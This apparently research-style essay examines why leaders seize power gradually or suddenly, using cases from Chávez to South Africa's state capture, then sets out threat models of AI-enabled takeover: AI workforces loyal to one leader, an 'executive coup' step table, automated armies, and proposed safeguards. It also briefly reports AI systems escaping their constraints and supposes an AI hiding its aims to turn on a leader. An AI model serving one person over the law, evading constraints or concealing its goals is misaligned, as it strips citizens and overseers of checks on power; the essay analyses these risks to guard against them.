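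Hindsight may also distort the trend. Laebens warns that experts who have watched Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary may now notice similar signs elsewhere more readily, and may know less about violations in earlier decades. Some of the growth in gradual takeovers could therefore come from closer attention. She also suggests that the growth may be real, because other leaders watched the same countries and copied their methods.

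### A fairer test

A better study would classify people by the levers they held before the attempt, then measure how fast they moved. Its definition of an attempt would mention neither office nor speed. It could start from Djuve and colleagues, who define a regime by the formal and informal rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. An attempt could then be any effort to change or evade those rules so that others can no longer remove the person who makes it. The study would include failures and plots the authorities uncovered.

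Researchers would next record each person's position at a fixed time before the first known move, perhaps a year. For heads of government, they would note whether the ruling party could amend the constitution alone, who appointed judges and prosecutors, and which emergency powers the law allowed. The date matters because a gradual takeover gives the leader new powers. Chávez's side held only about a third of the seats in Venezuela's legislature when he won the presidency. A researcher who measured his powers a few years later would mistake powers he gained through a gradual takeover for the reason he chose one.

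Outsiders also need to be separated by type, and coup researchers have begun to do this. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) argue in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* that a lack of global data on who coup-makers are and what they want has held research back. Their Colpus dataset is meant to fill the gap. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) distinguish coups by leading officers, who struggle with civilian elites inside the ruling coalition, from coups by lower and middle ranks, who challenge the regime from outside the political elite. A senior general has more lawful influence than a captain, so if such influence matters, generals should show more signs of slow manoeuvring before a coup.

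Other researchers, who did not know these scores, would then measure pace as the number of separate moves and the days between the first and the last. Pace is hard to measure. Djuve and colleagues try to date regime changes to the day, but some changes happen in stages. Mussolini became prime minister under the existing constitution in October 1922 and changed the electoral law only in November 1923, and they treat the months in between as a separate, transitional regime. Zhu gives each incremental extension the date of one pivotal event, such as a vote or referendum, which makes a slow process look like a single act. Fully blind scoring is probably impossible, since anyone qualified to measure Erdoğan's pace already knows what powers he had.

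This explanation predicts that people with more usable levers take power in more steps over a longer time, whether or not they hold the top office. If levers predicted pace but the office itself added nothing, "incumbent" would be only a rough label for someone with many usable levers.

Popularity would still complicate the result, because a popular leader tends to win a large majority and, in Cinar's model, popularity also makes the lawful route more attractive in itself. The study should therefore compare leaders with similar support but different powers. Electoral systems sometimes create such pairs, because a small change in votes can decide whether a party wins enough seats to amend the constitution. Fidesz won slightly more seats than it needed in 2010, and the AKP won slightly fewer in 2002. Those two parties differed in too many other ways for this pair to settle the question, so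 a useful comparison would need dozens of close cases.

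## Incumbents who acted suddenly and outsiders who moved slowly

A comparison of dozens of matched leaders would take years to assemble. Until then, cases that seem to contradict the claim are the most useful evidence, because they show which part of the explanation fails. The best cases involve people who tried to take power both in and out of office, since their character and aims probably changed less than their position did.

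### Hugo Chávez, 1992 and 1999

Chávez spent ten years preparing a coup attempt that lasted less than a day. Ellner (2001), in *The Radical Potential of Chavismo in Venezuela*, traces the plot to 1982, when junior officers formed a secret group called the MBR-200. Over the next decade they held five secret congresses and set up regional branches, but this gave them no power over the government. Left-wing politicians wanted the uprising to coincide with a general strike they had set for April or May 1992, but Chávez feared that the authorities were about to discover the plot and moved the date up to 4 February. He laid down his arms that day, once it was clear that neither the air force nor the civilians he was counting on would join in.

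When Chávez left prison in 1994, he still rejected elections and urged his supporters not to vote. His fellow plotter Francisco Arias Cárdenas accepted a government post instead and was elected governor of the state of Zulia in 1995. Chávez's movement dropped its policy of abstention in April 1997, and he won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote. He changed his method more than a year before he held any office, perhaps because his fame from the coup made an election look winnable.

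As president, Chávez moved in steps, though the first ones came quickly. The parties he had beaten still controlled Congress and most state assemblies, and had traditionally dominated the Supreme Court and the electoral council. In an April 1999 referendum, 88 percent of voters approved his proposal for a constituent assembly, and 82 percent agreed that the assembly could define the limits of its own powers. Ellner describes how Chávez would repeatedly threaten a hostile institution with dissolution or mass protest, then back off and offer a compromise that left it open but unable to obstruct him. Congress, for example, could keep meeting if it cooperated with the assembly.

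The assembly's constitution lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, allowed immediate re-election and let the president dissolve the legislature in some circumstances. It won 71 percent of the vote in December 1999, according to the PBS programme Frontline/World. The old Congress ceased to exist the same month, and a hand-picked commission took its place until the elections of July 2000.

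The rest took a decade. Fox News' *Key events in Hugo Chavez's rise to power and presidency in Venezuela* records that Chavez's allies won all 167 seats in the legislature in 2005, when the opposition boycotted the election. He also relied repeatedly on enabling laws, which let a president govern by decree for a limited time. According to Age of Revolutions (2026), he overused them. He could act quickly when he was about to lose an advantage. After his allies lost their two-thirds majority in September 2010, the outgoing legislature gave him decree powers for 18 months that December.

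Chávez fits the claim, and unlike Erdoğan in his early years, he had extensive support in the armed forces. Ellner attributes his success in 1999 to this support, popular backing and an opposition in disarray. The military support let him threaten his rivals without fear of provoking a coup, yet he still chose the lawful route, as Cinar's model predicts. The evidence is limited, though, because seven years separate the two attempts, he had already seen the abrupt method fail, and officers who support a president may still refuse to close a parliament for him.

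### Adolf Hitler, 1923 and 1933

Hitler's career followed much the same course until he took office. On 8 November 1923 he and his allies burst into a meeting in a Munich beer hall and forced Bavaria's three leading officials at gunpoint to back a march on Berlin. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Beer Hall Putsch (Munich Putsch)*, the plotters failed to secure the city's communications and then let the three officials go. The officials then denounced the putsch and called in police and troops while Hitler hesitated for several hours. The next day police opened fire on his march, and the attempt collapsed. Hitler concluded that the Nazis could not destroy the republic by direct assault without the army and the police, and would have to subvert it from within.

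Hitler then spent eight years on electoral politics. The Nazis won 2.6 percent of the vote in the parliamentary election of 1928, 18 percent in 1930 and 37 percent in July 1932 (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Adolf Hitler and the Nazi Rise to Power, 1918–1933*). In September 1930 he told Germany's Supreme Court that he meant to destroy the republic by democratic means (Ryback 2026, *53 Days*).

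The votes gave Hitler no control over the government, so this only looks like an outsider taking power slowly. While the party was winning those votes, its paramilitary force, the SA, was also beating and killing opponents in the streets. When Hitler demanded the chancellorship after the July 1932 election, President Paul von Hindenburg refused. He had none of the office's powers until Hindenburg appointed him on 30 January 1933, after negotiations with a few right-wing politicians who hoped to use his popularity for their own purposes.

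As chancellor, Hitler moved far faster than Chávez. On 28 February, the day after a fire destroyed much of the parliament building, emergency decrees suspended the constitution's protections of personal freedom and legalised the arrest of political opponents, according to Facing History and Ourselves' *Dismantling Democracy*. On 23 March parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws that overrode the constitution. Many opposing deputies were in prison, in exile or in hiding. Some democrats voted for the act, including Theodor Heuss, who had warned against Hitler in a book the year before. He and his four party colleagues hoped it would bind Hitler to the existing legal system, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *How Hitler Created A Dictatorship in 53 Days*.

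Hitler was an incumbent who took power quickly, which refutes any simple rule that incumbents do so slowly. His case also counts against the prediction that people with more usable levers will take longer, because some levers work much faster than others. For example, Article 48 of the German constitution let the president bypass parliament at once if he judged there was an emergency.

Governments before Hitler's had routinely used Article 48, the emergency provision of the Weimar constitution. In July 1930 Hindenburg and Chancellor Heinrich Brüning used it to impose a budget that parliament opposed, and dissolved parliament when it objected. Two years later Chancellor Franz von Papen used it to take over the government of Prussia, home to about 60 percent of Germans, and removed its centrist and left-wing politicians from office. Papen was an incumbent who seized a great deal of power in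 one move, using authority that the constitution provided.

Hitler also had reason to hurry. The president had dismissed Brüning eight months earlier and could dismiss Hitler too, so a ten-year plan might have outlasted his time in office. Chávez had a fixed term, which gave him time to back off and offer compromises. This explanation is plausible, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of insecure office from the effects of emergency powers and SA violence.

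It's also unclear whether "sudden" is the right word for those 53 days. Air Mail's *53 Days*, a review of Ryback's book, describes Hitler as undoing democracy "bit by bit" and also "with alarming speed". He acted incrementally, through many separate moves, but made them in so little time that the process was close to abrupt. A takeover with many steps usually takes a long time, but emergency powers can let a leader complete them quickly.

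Both men are famous because they eventually won office. Most failed coup-makers never get a second chance, and a comparison like this leaves them out.

### Presidents who faced hostile legislatures

The three best-known self-coups of recent decades raise a narrower question, which is what each president could no longer do through his office.

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency as an outsider to the established parties, and his own party held about a fifth of the seats in Congress, so he could not reliably pass laws. By early 1992 Congress was amending and repealing decrees he had issued a few months earlier.

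Pedro Castillo, also of Peru, could not protect himself from removal. On 7 December 2022, hours before Congress was due to vote on removing him, he announced that he was dissolving it. The constitution allowed this only after Congress had refused confidence to two cabinets, which had not happened.

Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea could not pass laws or a budget without the opposition, which held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. The constitution gave him no power to dissolve the Assembly, so on 3 December 2024 he declared martial law. Within hours, 190 members reached the chamber and voted unanimously to lift martial law.

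Fujimori, Castillo and Yoon all fit the weak reading of the claim, which predicts that incumbents who act suddenly will be those whose legal means have stopped working, but this is only modest support. Many presidents govern without a majority and very few of them send soldiers to parliament, so being blocked can't be the whole cause. A deadline doesn't explain all three cases either, since Castillo expected to lose office that day while Yoon had more than two years left. Fujimori also judged the army better than the other two did. It backed him but refused to support Castillo, and the troops Yoon sent failed to stop the Assembly from voting.

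### Armies that keep a share of power

An army can hold political power for decades without openly running the government. Myanmar's generals, who had ruled since a coup in 1988, wrote a constitution in 2008 that reserved a quarter of parliament's seats for officers. Amendments needed more than three quarters of the votes, so the army could block them. The commander-in-chief chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, and the military's members of parliament could always install at least one vice-president.

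Myanmar's generals first took the state by force and then wrote these reserved powers into law while they were governing it, so the powers were not the slow, lawful gains of an outsider. Once civilians had won the 2015 election, the powers protected what the army already had but gave it no lawful way to get more. The civilian party won again by a slightly larger margin in November 2020, and the army responded with a coup. On 1 February 2021 soldiers detained the president. The vice-president, whom the army had nominated, took over his duties and invoked the constitution's emergency provisions to hand power to the commander-in-chief.

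Myanmar fits the claim, since the army wrote rules while it governed and seized power suddenly when it was out of office. It also refines the claim, because a reserved power that could not help the army expand its control gradually gave the coup a legal form.

Elischer's survey suggests that such privileges last. He lists eleven countries where soldiers entrenched themselves after coups in the 1990s or later, and the military lost its political influence only in Gambia. In Pakistan and Algeria, civilian politicians have reduced the army's role, but it still had a key role in choosing the president when he wrote. But his list includes only regimes that began with a coup, so it cannot show whether armies ever gain this kind of influence without one.

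### Coup-makers who later win elections

Bermeo calls a coup promissory when its makers present it as a defence of democracy and pledge to hold elections as soon as possible. Such coups rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards. She examines twelve that took place in democracies between 1990 and 2012. The coup-makers held the promised election in every case except Haiti. By her account, they or their allies won six of the eleven elections and their opponents won five.

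Two of these winners had led the coup themselves. Frank Bainimarama, a naval officer, seized power in Fiji in 2006, ruled by decree for more than seven years and won the 2014 election with 59 percent of the vote. Yahya Jammeh took over Gambia in 1994 and organised two sham elections. He won a third election in 2001 with 53 percent, and European Union and Commonwealth observers judged that one free and fair.

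Promissory coups fit the claim. Each man took office in a single move and had governed for years before the elections, though he might look like a patient politician building a mandate from the elections alone. Promising a vote may give new rulers time to consolidate power, because opponents who expect one soon have something to lose by resisting now.

It is less clear that coup-makers won these elections because of the powers of office. If they did, those who held power longer before the vote should have done better. Honduras voted five months after its coup and the coup's backers won, though the ousted president boycotted the election. Pakistan's generals waited more than six years and lost. Promising elections can also go wrong for the army. Thailand's officers kept their promise in December 2007, and allies of the prime minister they had ousted won. When the army seized power again in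 May 2014, it did not promise elections.

### Rebels who govern before they win

Some rebels run their own government for years before they reach the capital. In 2017 the Syrian Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham set up a civilian administration with ministries, courts and taxes in the north-western province of Idlib. It began an offensive at the end of November 2024, and its fighters entered Damascus on 8 December.

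For seven years, then, an outsider increased its power step by step, unlawfully and in full view of the government. This contradicts the idea that outsiders can move slowly only if their steps are lawful or hidden. The group could do this because the government could not reach it. Turkish troops were stationed in Idlib, and the front line barely moved after a ceasefire in March 2020. The province gave the rebels revenue, recruits and officials, much as holding office would have, but none of their decrees applied in Damascus, which they then took in less than two weeks.

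Gradual rebel rule refutes the claim that outsiders act suddenly if power means control over people. If power means control of the state, rebel rule looks more like a long preparation, including years of fighting, followed by an abrupt attempt. Either way, the case supports limiting the claim to challengers within the government's reach.

### State capture in South Africa

A commission led by Raymond Zondo, then South Africa's deputy chief justice, began investigating the Gupta family's influence in 2018 and heard about 300 witnesses over more than 400 days. It found that state capture had taken place "on an extensive scale", according to the South African government's *State Capture Commission of Inquiry frequently asked questions*. The commission estimated that capture had tainted about R57 billion of public spending, more than 97 percent of it at the electricity company Eskom and the transport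 company Transnet. At least R15 billion of that money reached the Guptas' network.

The commission described how members of the network arranged strategic appointments and dismissals at public bodies, reorganised procurement, weakened law enforcement and the intelligence services, and undermined oversight. An elected incumbent who dismantles checks does much the same, but the Guptas had no legal power to do any of it and depended on people who did, above all President Jacob Zuma. Their connection with him began in an ordinary way, with a job the family gave his son Duduzane at a time when others avoided the Zumas (Holden, 2023, *State capture was only the first step*).

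Secrecy delayed the public's reaction, but parliament could have stopped this earlier. The governing African National Congress (ANC) had a majority large enough to control oversight of the executive, according to the State Capture Commission's *State Capture Established*, which also cites substantial evidence that the party received money from businesses accused of winning contracts corruptly. The ANC's majority delayed parliament's reaction. The parliamentary committee responsible for state companies refused a request for an inquiry in early 2016 and agreed to one only in May 2017.

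The Guptas relied on Zuma's powers, which proved less secure than their own money. In January 2018 Zuma had to appoint the commission after an ombudswoman's report and a court ruling. A month later the ANC forced him out to limit the damage to the party, according to Gulf Times. The Guptas then lost the use of his powers, and they held no office of their own.

The Guptas may not have been trying to take power at all. The commission concluded that the project went beyond money and aimed at "securing future power" and control over the political order, or large parts of it. Holden also sees the theft as a first step towards transforming the state. The payments are easier to prove than this aim. If the family only wanted to get rich, the case does not test the claim. If the commission is right, the case refutes the strong reading, because an outsider moved slowly for years with considerable success.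 It refines the weak reading, because the Guptas hid their steps and used powers that belonged to an incumbent. Any company a government depends on, including an AI company, might be able to gain power in a similar way.

### The revised claim

These cases support a version of the claim based on the means people have. Among people within the government's reach, those who have lawful or unobserved steps towards more power tend to take them one at a time, while those who have none, or whose steps stop working, tend to try to seize power suddenly. Holding the top office is the most common source of such steps, because few other positions combine the power to make appointments and issue decrees with influence over a legislature. However, the Guptas had such steps without holding the top office, and a president who faces a hostile parliament may have very few left.

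Lawful means allow a gradual takeover but don't require one. An incumbent who has emergency powers and fears dismissal may act within the law and still finish in weeks. The revised claim therefore has to specify which powers a person holds, because a simple count would have wrongly suggested in February 1933 that Hitler would move gradually.

The revised claim is as easy as the weak reading to stretch to fit a case after the event, so researchers would again have to record each person's means in advance. For outsiders, the claim would be in doubt if plotters in the capital who had no lawful powers and did not act in secret often gained power over several years without anyone arresting them.

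## Heads of government and advanced AI

If people take power gradually when lawful or unobserved steps are available, a head of government with a friendly legislature has more reason than almost anyone to go slowly. Advanced AI could strengthen that tendency by giving the government enough staff to use powers that now go mostly unused, which would add to the available steps. It could also undo the tendency by giving the leader soldiers and officials who never refuse an order, which would make a sudden move much safer for the leader.

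### How AI could extend the powers of office

Most governments have more legal power than they can use. Forethought points out that this is often because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would remove this limit. Suppose a government dislikes 500 media owners and party donors, one in five of whom has broken some minor rule. If its inspectors can examine 50 of them a year, they will find about 10 violations a year. Software that could examine all 500 would find about 100, and the government could then choose whom to prosecute without changing any law.

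In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) worries about a government that prosecutes everybody. He imagines a single system that identifies every person who has overstayed an American visa and sends officers after all of them. Legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore small cases, so such "perfect enforcement" would punish people far more severely than the legislators intended. Enforcing the law equally against everyone would be a poor way to target opponents, but a government with a complete list of violations can also enforce the law selectively, as incumbents already do.

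Officials have their own opinions, and they can delay an instruction, misread it, refuse it or tell a journalist about it. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks the difficulty of governing nearly three million federal employees has limited presidents more than the constitution has. AI systems with singular loyalty, which obey one person or a small group rather than the law or an institution, would remove this difficulty. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch, and the systems put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him go ahead.

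A president could want AI systems loyal only to him without plotting anything. Leaders like staff who carry out their instructions, which they have legitimate authority to give. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law, and a war or disaster may leave no time to decide before the system goes into use. Rozenshtein thinks a government could come close to this kind of loyalty with existing tools, by training a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts and using it to check whether every memo matches his preferences. He reports that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, an office created to cut the federal government, used a language model made by Meta to sort employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. That is a much smaller task than running an agency, but the same software could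 look for signs of dissent.

A government could also bring the most advanced AI development into one national project. A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI. There are serious reasons to consider this, such as keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and rival states. But the few officials in charge might then have exclusive access to the most advanced AI capabilities. An opposition party challenging the government in court or at an election would face AI strategists and lawyers far better than its own.

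In many countries the head of state is also the formal commander of the armed forces. Forethought describes a scenario in which a country replaces soldiers with AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. Current military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal, so a machine that refused an unlawful order would be a new kind of system. A leader would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

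### A fictional takeover, step by step

In the terms used here, Forethought's "executive coup" scenario is an executive aggrandizement that ends in a self-coup. It is set in an unnamed country, so the judgements about lawfulness below are rough.

| Step | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|
| The head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency, citing national security | Usually, if the legislature agrees or an existing power covers it |
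| He gains sole use of a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis | Unclear, because few laws anticipate it |
| His party wins landslide victories through finely targeted messages and influence campaigns | Winning is, but using state resources for a party's campaign often is not |
| He puts the population under surveillance and takes selected opponents to court | Partly, depending on the surveillance laws and the merits of each case |
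| He launches a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and blames a foreign power | No |
| He invokes emergency powers | In form, but on false grounds |
| He dissolves the legislature and replaces it with his own governing body | No, under most constitutions |

The first four steps resemble what elected leaders have done without AI. The cyberattack is a serious crime, but the public sees only what looks like a foreign attack and a lawful response to it. The leader does nothing openly unlawful until the last step, when few effective checks remain. Under the revised claim, we would expect a well-placed incumbent to behave this way, and he needs no military AI to do it.

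The cyberattack is the most doubtful part of the scenario. Foreign governments and private security companies would also investigate it, and the accused country would have strong reason to expose the lie. The leader is safe only if his AI is so much better than theirs that they cannot trace the attack. The landslides depend on a similar advantage in persuasion. The scenario therefore depends more on exclusive access to AI than on how capable the AI is. If the opposition and outside investigators had systems nearly as good, the leader would probably have to stop at the fourth step or risk discovery.

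### Emergencies and slow checks

A head of government also has a simpler advantage over anyone else who might use AI to seize a state. A company that wanted an army would have to build one while the government watched, but a president already commands one, and most soldiers and officials see obeying him as their job. The rapid arrival of very powerful AI would probably look like an emergency, in which people expect the executive to act first.

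A president could gain power through many steps that have a reasonable explanation, such as taking control of a dangerous AI project, posting troops at data centres or restricting who may use certain systems. An official who is unsure whether such an order is legal risks his career by refusing and very little by complying. The president therefore needs few active supporters, as long as possible opponents stay uncertain. Lawsuits take months or years and elections come at fixed intervals, so a measure may give the president what he wanted before courts or voters can act against it.

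American law gives presidents a good deal of room to expand their power through emergencies. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies in force at once, and finds that courts have mostly deferred to presidents who cite national security. Important exceptions include *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Earlier emergencies ended, but Rozenshtein argues that AI would give foreign adversaries a permanent means of attack, so the threat that justifies emergency powers might never recede. An AI system might also help decide what counts as a threat.

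He also borrows the phrase "double black box" from the law professor Ashley Deeks. The inner box is an AI system whose decisions nobody can fully explain, and the outer one is national security secrecy. A congressional committee could not see such a system and would struggle to understand it even with access. In his example, American military AI detects an intrusion into the electrical grid and disables the attacker's networks within about three minutes. The president learns of the operation afterward, at breakfast, which partly undercuts the argument because he has lost some control as well as escaping oversight.

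AI could also make a leader more reluctant to leave office. Most of the leaders in Laebens's study who left office after trying to weaken checks on their power later faced legal charges. A leader who has built powerful AI tools for surveillance and prosecution would have to hand them to a successor who might use them against him.

One objection is that rich, long-established democracies almost never have coups. But that record is mainly about soldiers seizing power, and Svolik found no sign that a democracy's age protects it from its own incumbents. The objection still has some merit, since few of the best-known takeovers happened in old, wealthy democracies.

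### American presidential power in October 2026

Recent changes in American presidential power mostly concern the control of officials, and AI only indirectly. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for any reason. The FTC enforces some 80 statutes covering almost every part of the economy. Since 1914 the law had let presidents remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts.

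The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, so the officials who use that power must answer to him. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected the commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire the members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. An American president can now create vacancies in these agencies by sending a letter, whereas Orbán had to lower the judges' retirement age to create vacancies in the courts.

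The ruling has limits, since the Senate must still confirm replacements. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. According to TPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), that vote was 5–4 and lets Lisa Cook keep her seat on the Fed's board until lower courts resolve her case. In the removal ruling, the majority also argued that voters can hold a president responsible for officials only if he can dismiss them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called that ruling "grievously wrong" and thought it raised the president above the other branches. Later presidents of either party will inherit the removal power.

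The effect on AI depends largely on how far the Court extends this reasoning. The Congressional Research Service notes that it may also affect civil servants' protection from dismissal. Without that protection, a president could fire staff who object and replace them with software that does not. A government lawyer could then argue that a system doing an official's work must be under the president's control, as the official was. Rozenshtein anticipated this argument eight months before the ruling. He observed that if the president is the only official elected by the whole nation, a system that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions looks like perfect accountability. He takes this as a reason to doubt the legal theory.

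The measures on AI itself give the president much less. On 29 September, leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal and external reviews of their work, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it adds no legal power to compel a company, though presidents can also pressure firms informally. Trump called it "morally binding", as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports, and he has resisted tighter regulation.

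On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. In the post quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Trump presented the force as following from the accord and gave it the task of keeping the United States ahead in "Super Intelligence", his preferred term for AI. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role.

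The force does not run any AI development, so it is far from the central agency in Forethought's scenario. Besides Clayton, its members include Emil Michael, the defence department's head of research, Scott Kupor, who runs the office that manages the federal workforce, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC. Coordinating AI policy among these offices is ordinary for a government, but it also means that one group close to the president deals with intelligence, military research, federal staffing and the regulation of companies. Since June, the FTC's commissioners have had no protection from dismissal. The force's report may show whether the administration wants to stay a coordinator or take charge of development. A plan for a central project would bring the country closer to the first step in Forethought's scenario.

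### China as a contrasting case

Chinese leaders have fewer checks left to remove, so AI would mainly help them keep power. Rozenshtein describes leaked documents from a Chinese company, GoLaxy, about a "Smart Propaganda System" that monitors millions of social media posts a day and writes personalised replies that look authentic. He says the government has used it against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. This supports his claim that a state can flood public debate with today's tools, although the documents do not show how many people changed their minds.

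Even a ruler who isn't constrained by courts or elections depends on subordinates who might overthrow him. Obedient AI could protect him from them without the purges and rival forces that have contributed to civil wars in other countries. His government could introduce it one office at a time for ordinary administrative reasons, without revealing to anyone outside the leadership that it also removed the last people able to refuse an order. He would be gaining power gradually even though he had no courts or elections to get around.

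### What could stop an incumbent

The case for worry so far has given little weight to the people who would resist. Courts can act quickly when they choose to, and even the Court that decided *Slaughter* protected the Federal Reserve. Congress can still abolish agencies, take back the powers it gave them, or require a supermajority of commissioners for important decisions. But Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that Congress may need enough votes to override a veto to reduce a president's regulatory power.

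In federal countries, national leaders have to deal with regional governments they cannot dismiss. American states run elections, and some, including California, have passed their own AI laws, while Congress has not passed a broad AI law. In Brazil, governors with their own budgets limited what Bolsonaro could do.

Officials and soldiers have often stopped power grabs by refusing to take part. Malawi's army would not cooperate with attempts in that country, and the troops Yoon Suk Yeol sent to South Korea's National Assembly failed to stop its vote. AI systems loyal only to the leader would remove this check, so its past success is weak evidence that it would protect a country that has automated its army.

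AI could also help an incumbent's opponents. Turkish governments used omnibus bills and shortened procedures to leave the opposition little time to respond. An opposition party with a capable AI system could read a long bill overnight, find the clause about the courts and explain it to voters the next morning. The incumbent's small steps succeed partly because they are hard to follow, so widely available AI might hurt him more than it helps. Forethought agrees that actors could keep each other in check if everybody had access to the strongest capabilities, but it fears that few people will.

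Forethought also limits its claim to AI far more capable than anything that existed when it wrote in April 2025. Six months later, Rozenshtein said that existing tools, or those of the next few years, would be enough for everything he described. Both can be right, because Rozenshtein writes mainly about a president who extends his powers through a government that still employs people, while Forethought's most alarming cases involve a leader who no longer needs people. AI has improved considerably since then, but Forethought's condition includes physical work as well as thinking, and no country has replaced its soldiers with machines.

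A leader would also have to trust the systems. Khaleej Times mentions a series of incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints, beginning with a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A president who relied on such software for a self-coup would be taking a considerable risk. Forethought replies that he might not recognize the risk, because a system that hides its aims could help him take power and then turn on him.

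### Gradual steps and a sudden finish

Cinar's comparison between a lawful route and a self-coup helps to show how AI could change an incumbent's choice. With invented numbers, let the lawful route have an 80 percent chance of success, a gain of 100 and a loss of 20 if it fails. Its expected value is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76.

Suppose a failed self-coup is worth −100 to a leader, and a successful one only 80, because officials cooperate grudgingly with a ruler who has broken the constitution. If p is the chance that the self-coup succeeds, its expected value is 80p − 100(1 − p). This exceeds 76, the value of the lawful route, only when p is above about 98 percent, so almost any leader would choose the lawful route.

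Automated officials and soldiers would make grudging cooperation matter less, so the gain from a self-coup might rise to 100, which would lower the required chance of success to 88 percent. They would also raise the actual chance of success. In Singh's account, coups fail when officers begin to expect failure and change sides. Machines that obey one person would not change sides, so a self-coup could survive early setbacks.

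AI could also improve the lawful route. If better persuasion and enforcement raised its chance of success to 95 percent, its value would be 94, and a self-coup would need a 97 percent chance of success to compete. A leader who is nearly certain to win by lawful means has little reason to use an automated army. AI's effect therefore depends largely on which tools arrive first. Tools for surveillance, propaganda and legal drafting already exist and suit a patient incumbent, while automated armies do not exist yet. For now, if AI affects how quickly heads of government take power, it should make the process more gradual.

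Advanced AI may, however, let heads of government take these steps faster. Hungary's governing party needed years to pass thousands of pages of new law, and a large AI workforce could draft as much in days. Parliament would still have to vote, but a leader with emergency powers can skip the slow steps and complete many others within months, as Hitler did after becoming chancellor.

Once a leader commands automated forces, the last step in taking power could be as sudden as a coup. He might even have to hurry, because exclusive access lasts only until a rival catches up, and a leader whose term is ending cannot count on his successor to leave him alone. The most plausible sequence is a gradual start under lawful powers followed by an abrupt finish, as in Forethought's scenario. Opponents would then get the most useful warning from routine administrative decisions made long before the finish,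 such as whose orders a military system must follow.

### Safeguards for this route

Because an incumbent can defend each small step, the most useful rules limit how much power the steps can add up to. Forethought, for example, recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, however reasonable each addition to that person's command might look. A military could give small groups of systems to different lower-ranking officers, or require several people to approve any large operation, possibly with a court able to veto it. It could also buy from several independent suppliers and fit remote off-switches that do not depend on the AI's own judgement. More speculatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. That rule would have to hold even when a president claims, in an emergency, that foreign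 agents are among them.

Forethought wants the civil service's AI systems to follow the law and not serve partisan interests. It would also give representatives of all parties access to strategic AI, so that the opposition would have as good an adviser as the president. If a country builds a central AI project, legislative committees, courts and preferably allied governments should oversee it. Rozenshtein proposes that emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, and that Congress approve high-capability systems before the executive uses them. He would also create an independent inspector general for AI with access to classified systems.

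Rozenshtein acknowledges that a president can veto limits on his own power, interpret them narrowly or classify the system they apply to, and that officials who must approve an AI's decisions may simply sign whatever it produces. Under *Slaughter*, a president may also be able to dismiss the overseer. Safeguards outside the executive should therefore last longer. Congress could hire its own technical staff by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise it. AI companies could write limits on use into government contracts, which a government cannot change alone, though it can press the company to agree.

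Leaders may also be more willing to limit loyal AI systems before they have them, when they have nothing to give up and may worry more about what an opponent would do with such systems. Forethought hopes that powerful people will accept limits while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. An American president who expects the other party to win the next election has a practical reason to sign a law setting such limits, but less reason once he controls the systems it would restrict.

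## Leaders of AI companies

For now, a president who wants AI systems that obey him has to get them from a private company. The company's chief executive is an incumbent there but an outsider to the state. The revised claim therefore predicts that he will weaken the checks on his power inside the company in small steps that he can defend. It also predicts that he will move slowly against the state only while he has lawful or hidden steps to take, and will otherwise try to finish taking power before anyone can react.

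### The levers of a chief executive

A company's main internal checks are the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive; the shareholders, who normally elect the board; and the employees, who can object or resign.

Share classes with unequal votes can let a founder decide shareholder votes alone, even with a small stake. If he owns 10 percent of the shares, and each of his carries ten votes while every other share carries one, he has 100 votes for every 90 held by the other owners. That gives him about 53 percent of the votes, enough to choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him. Unlike a president, he doesn't have to win elections to keep his majority, as long as he keeps the shares.

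Chief executives without such shares can still influence who fills vacant board seats. They can also propose a restructuring, which moves the business into a new legal entity with new rules. This is the closest a company comes to adopting a new constitution, and it needs approval from the board and sometimes the state.

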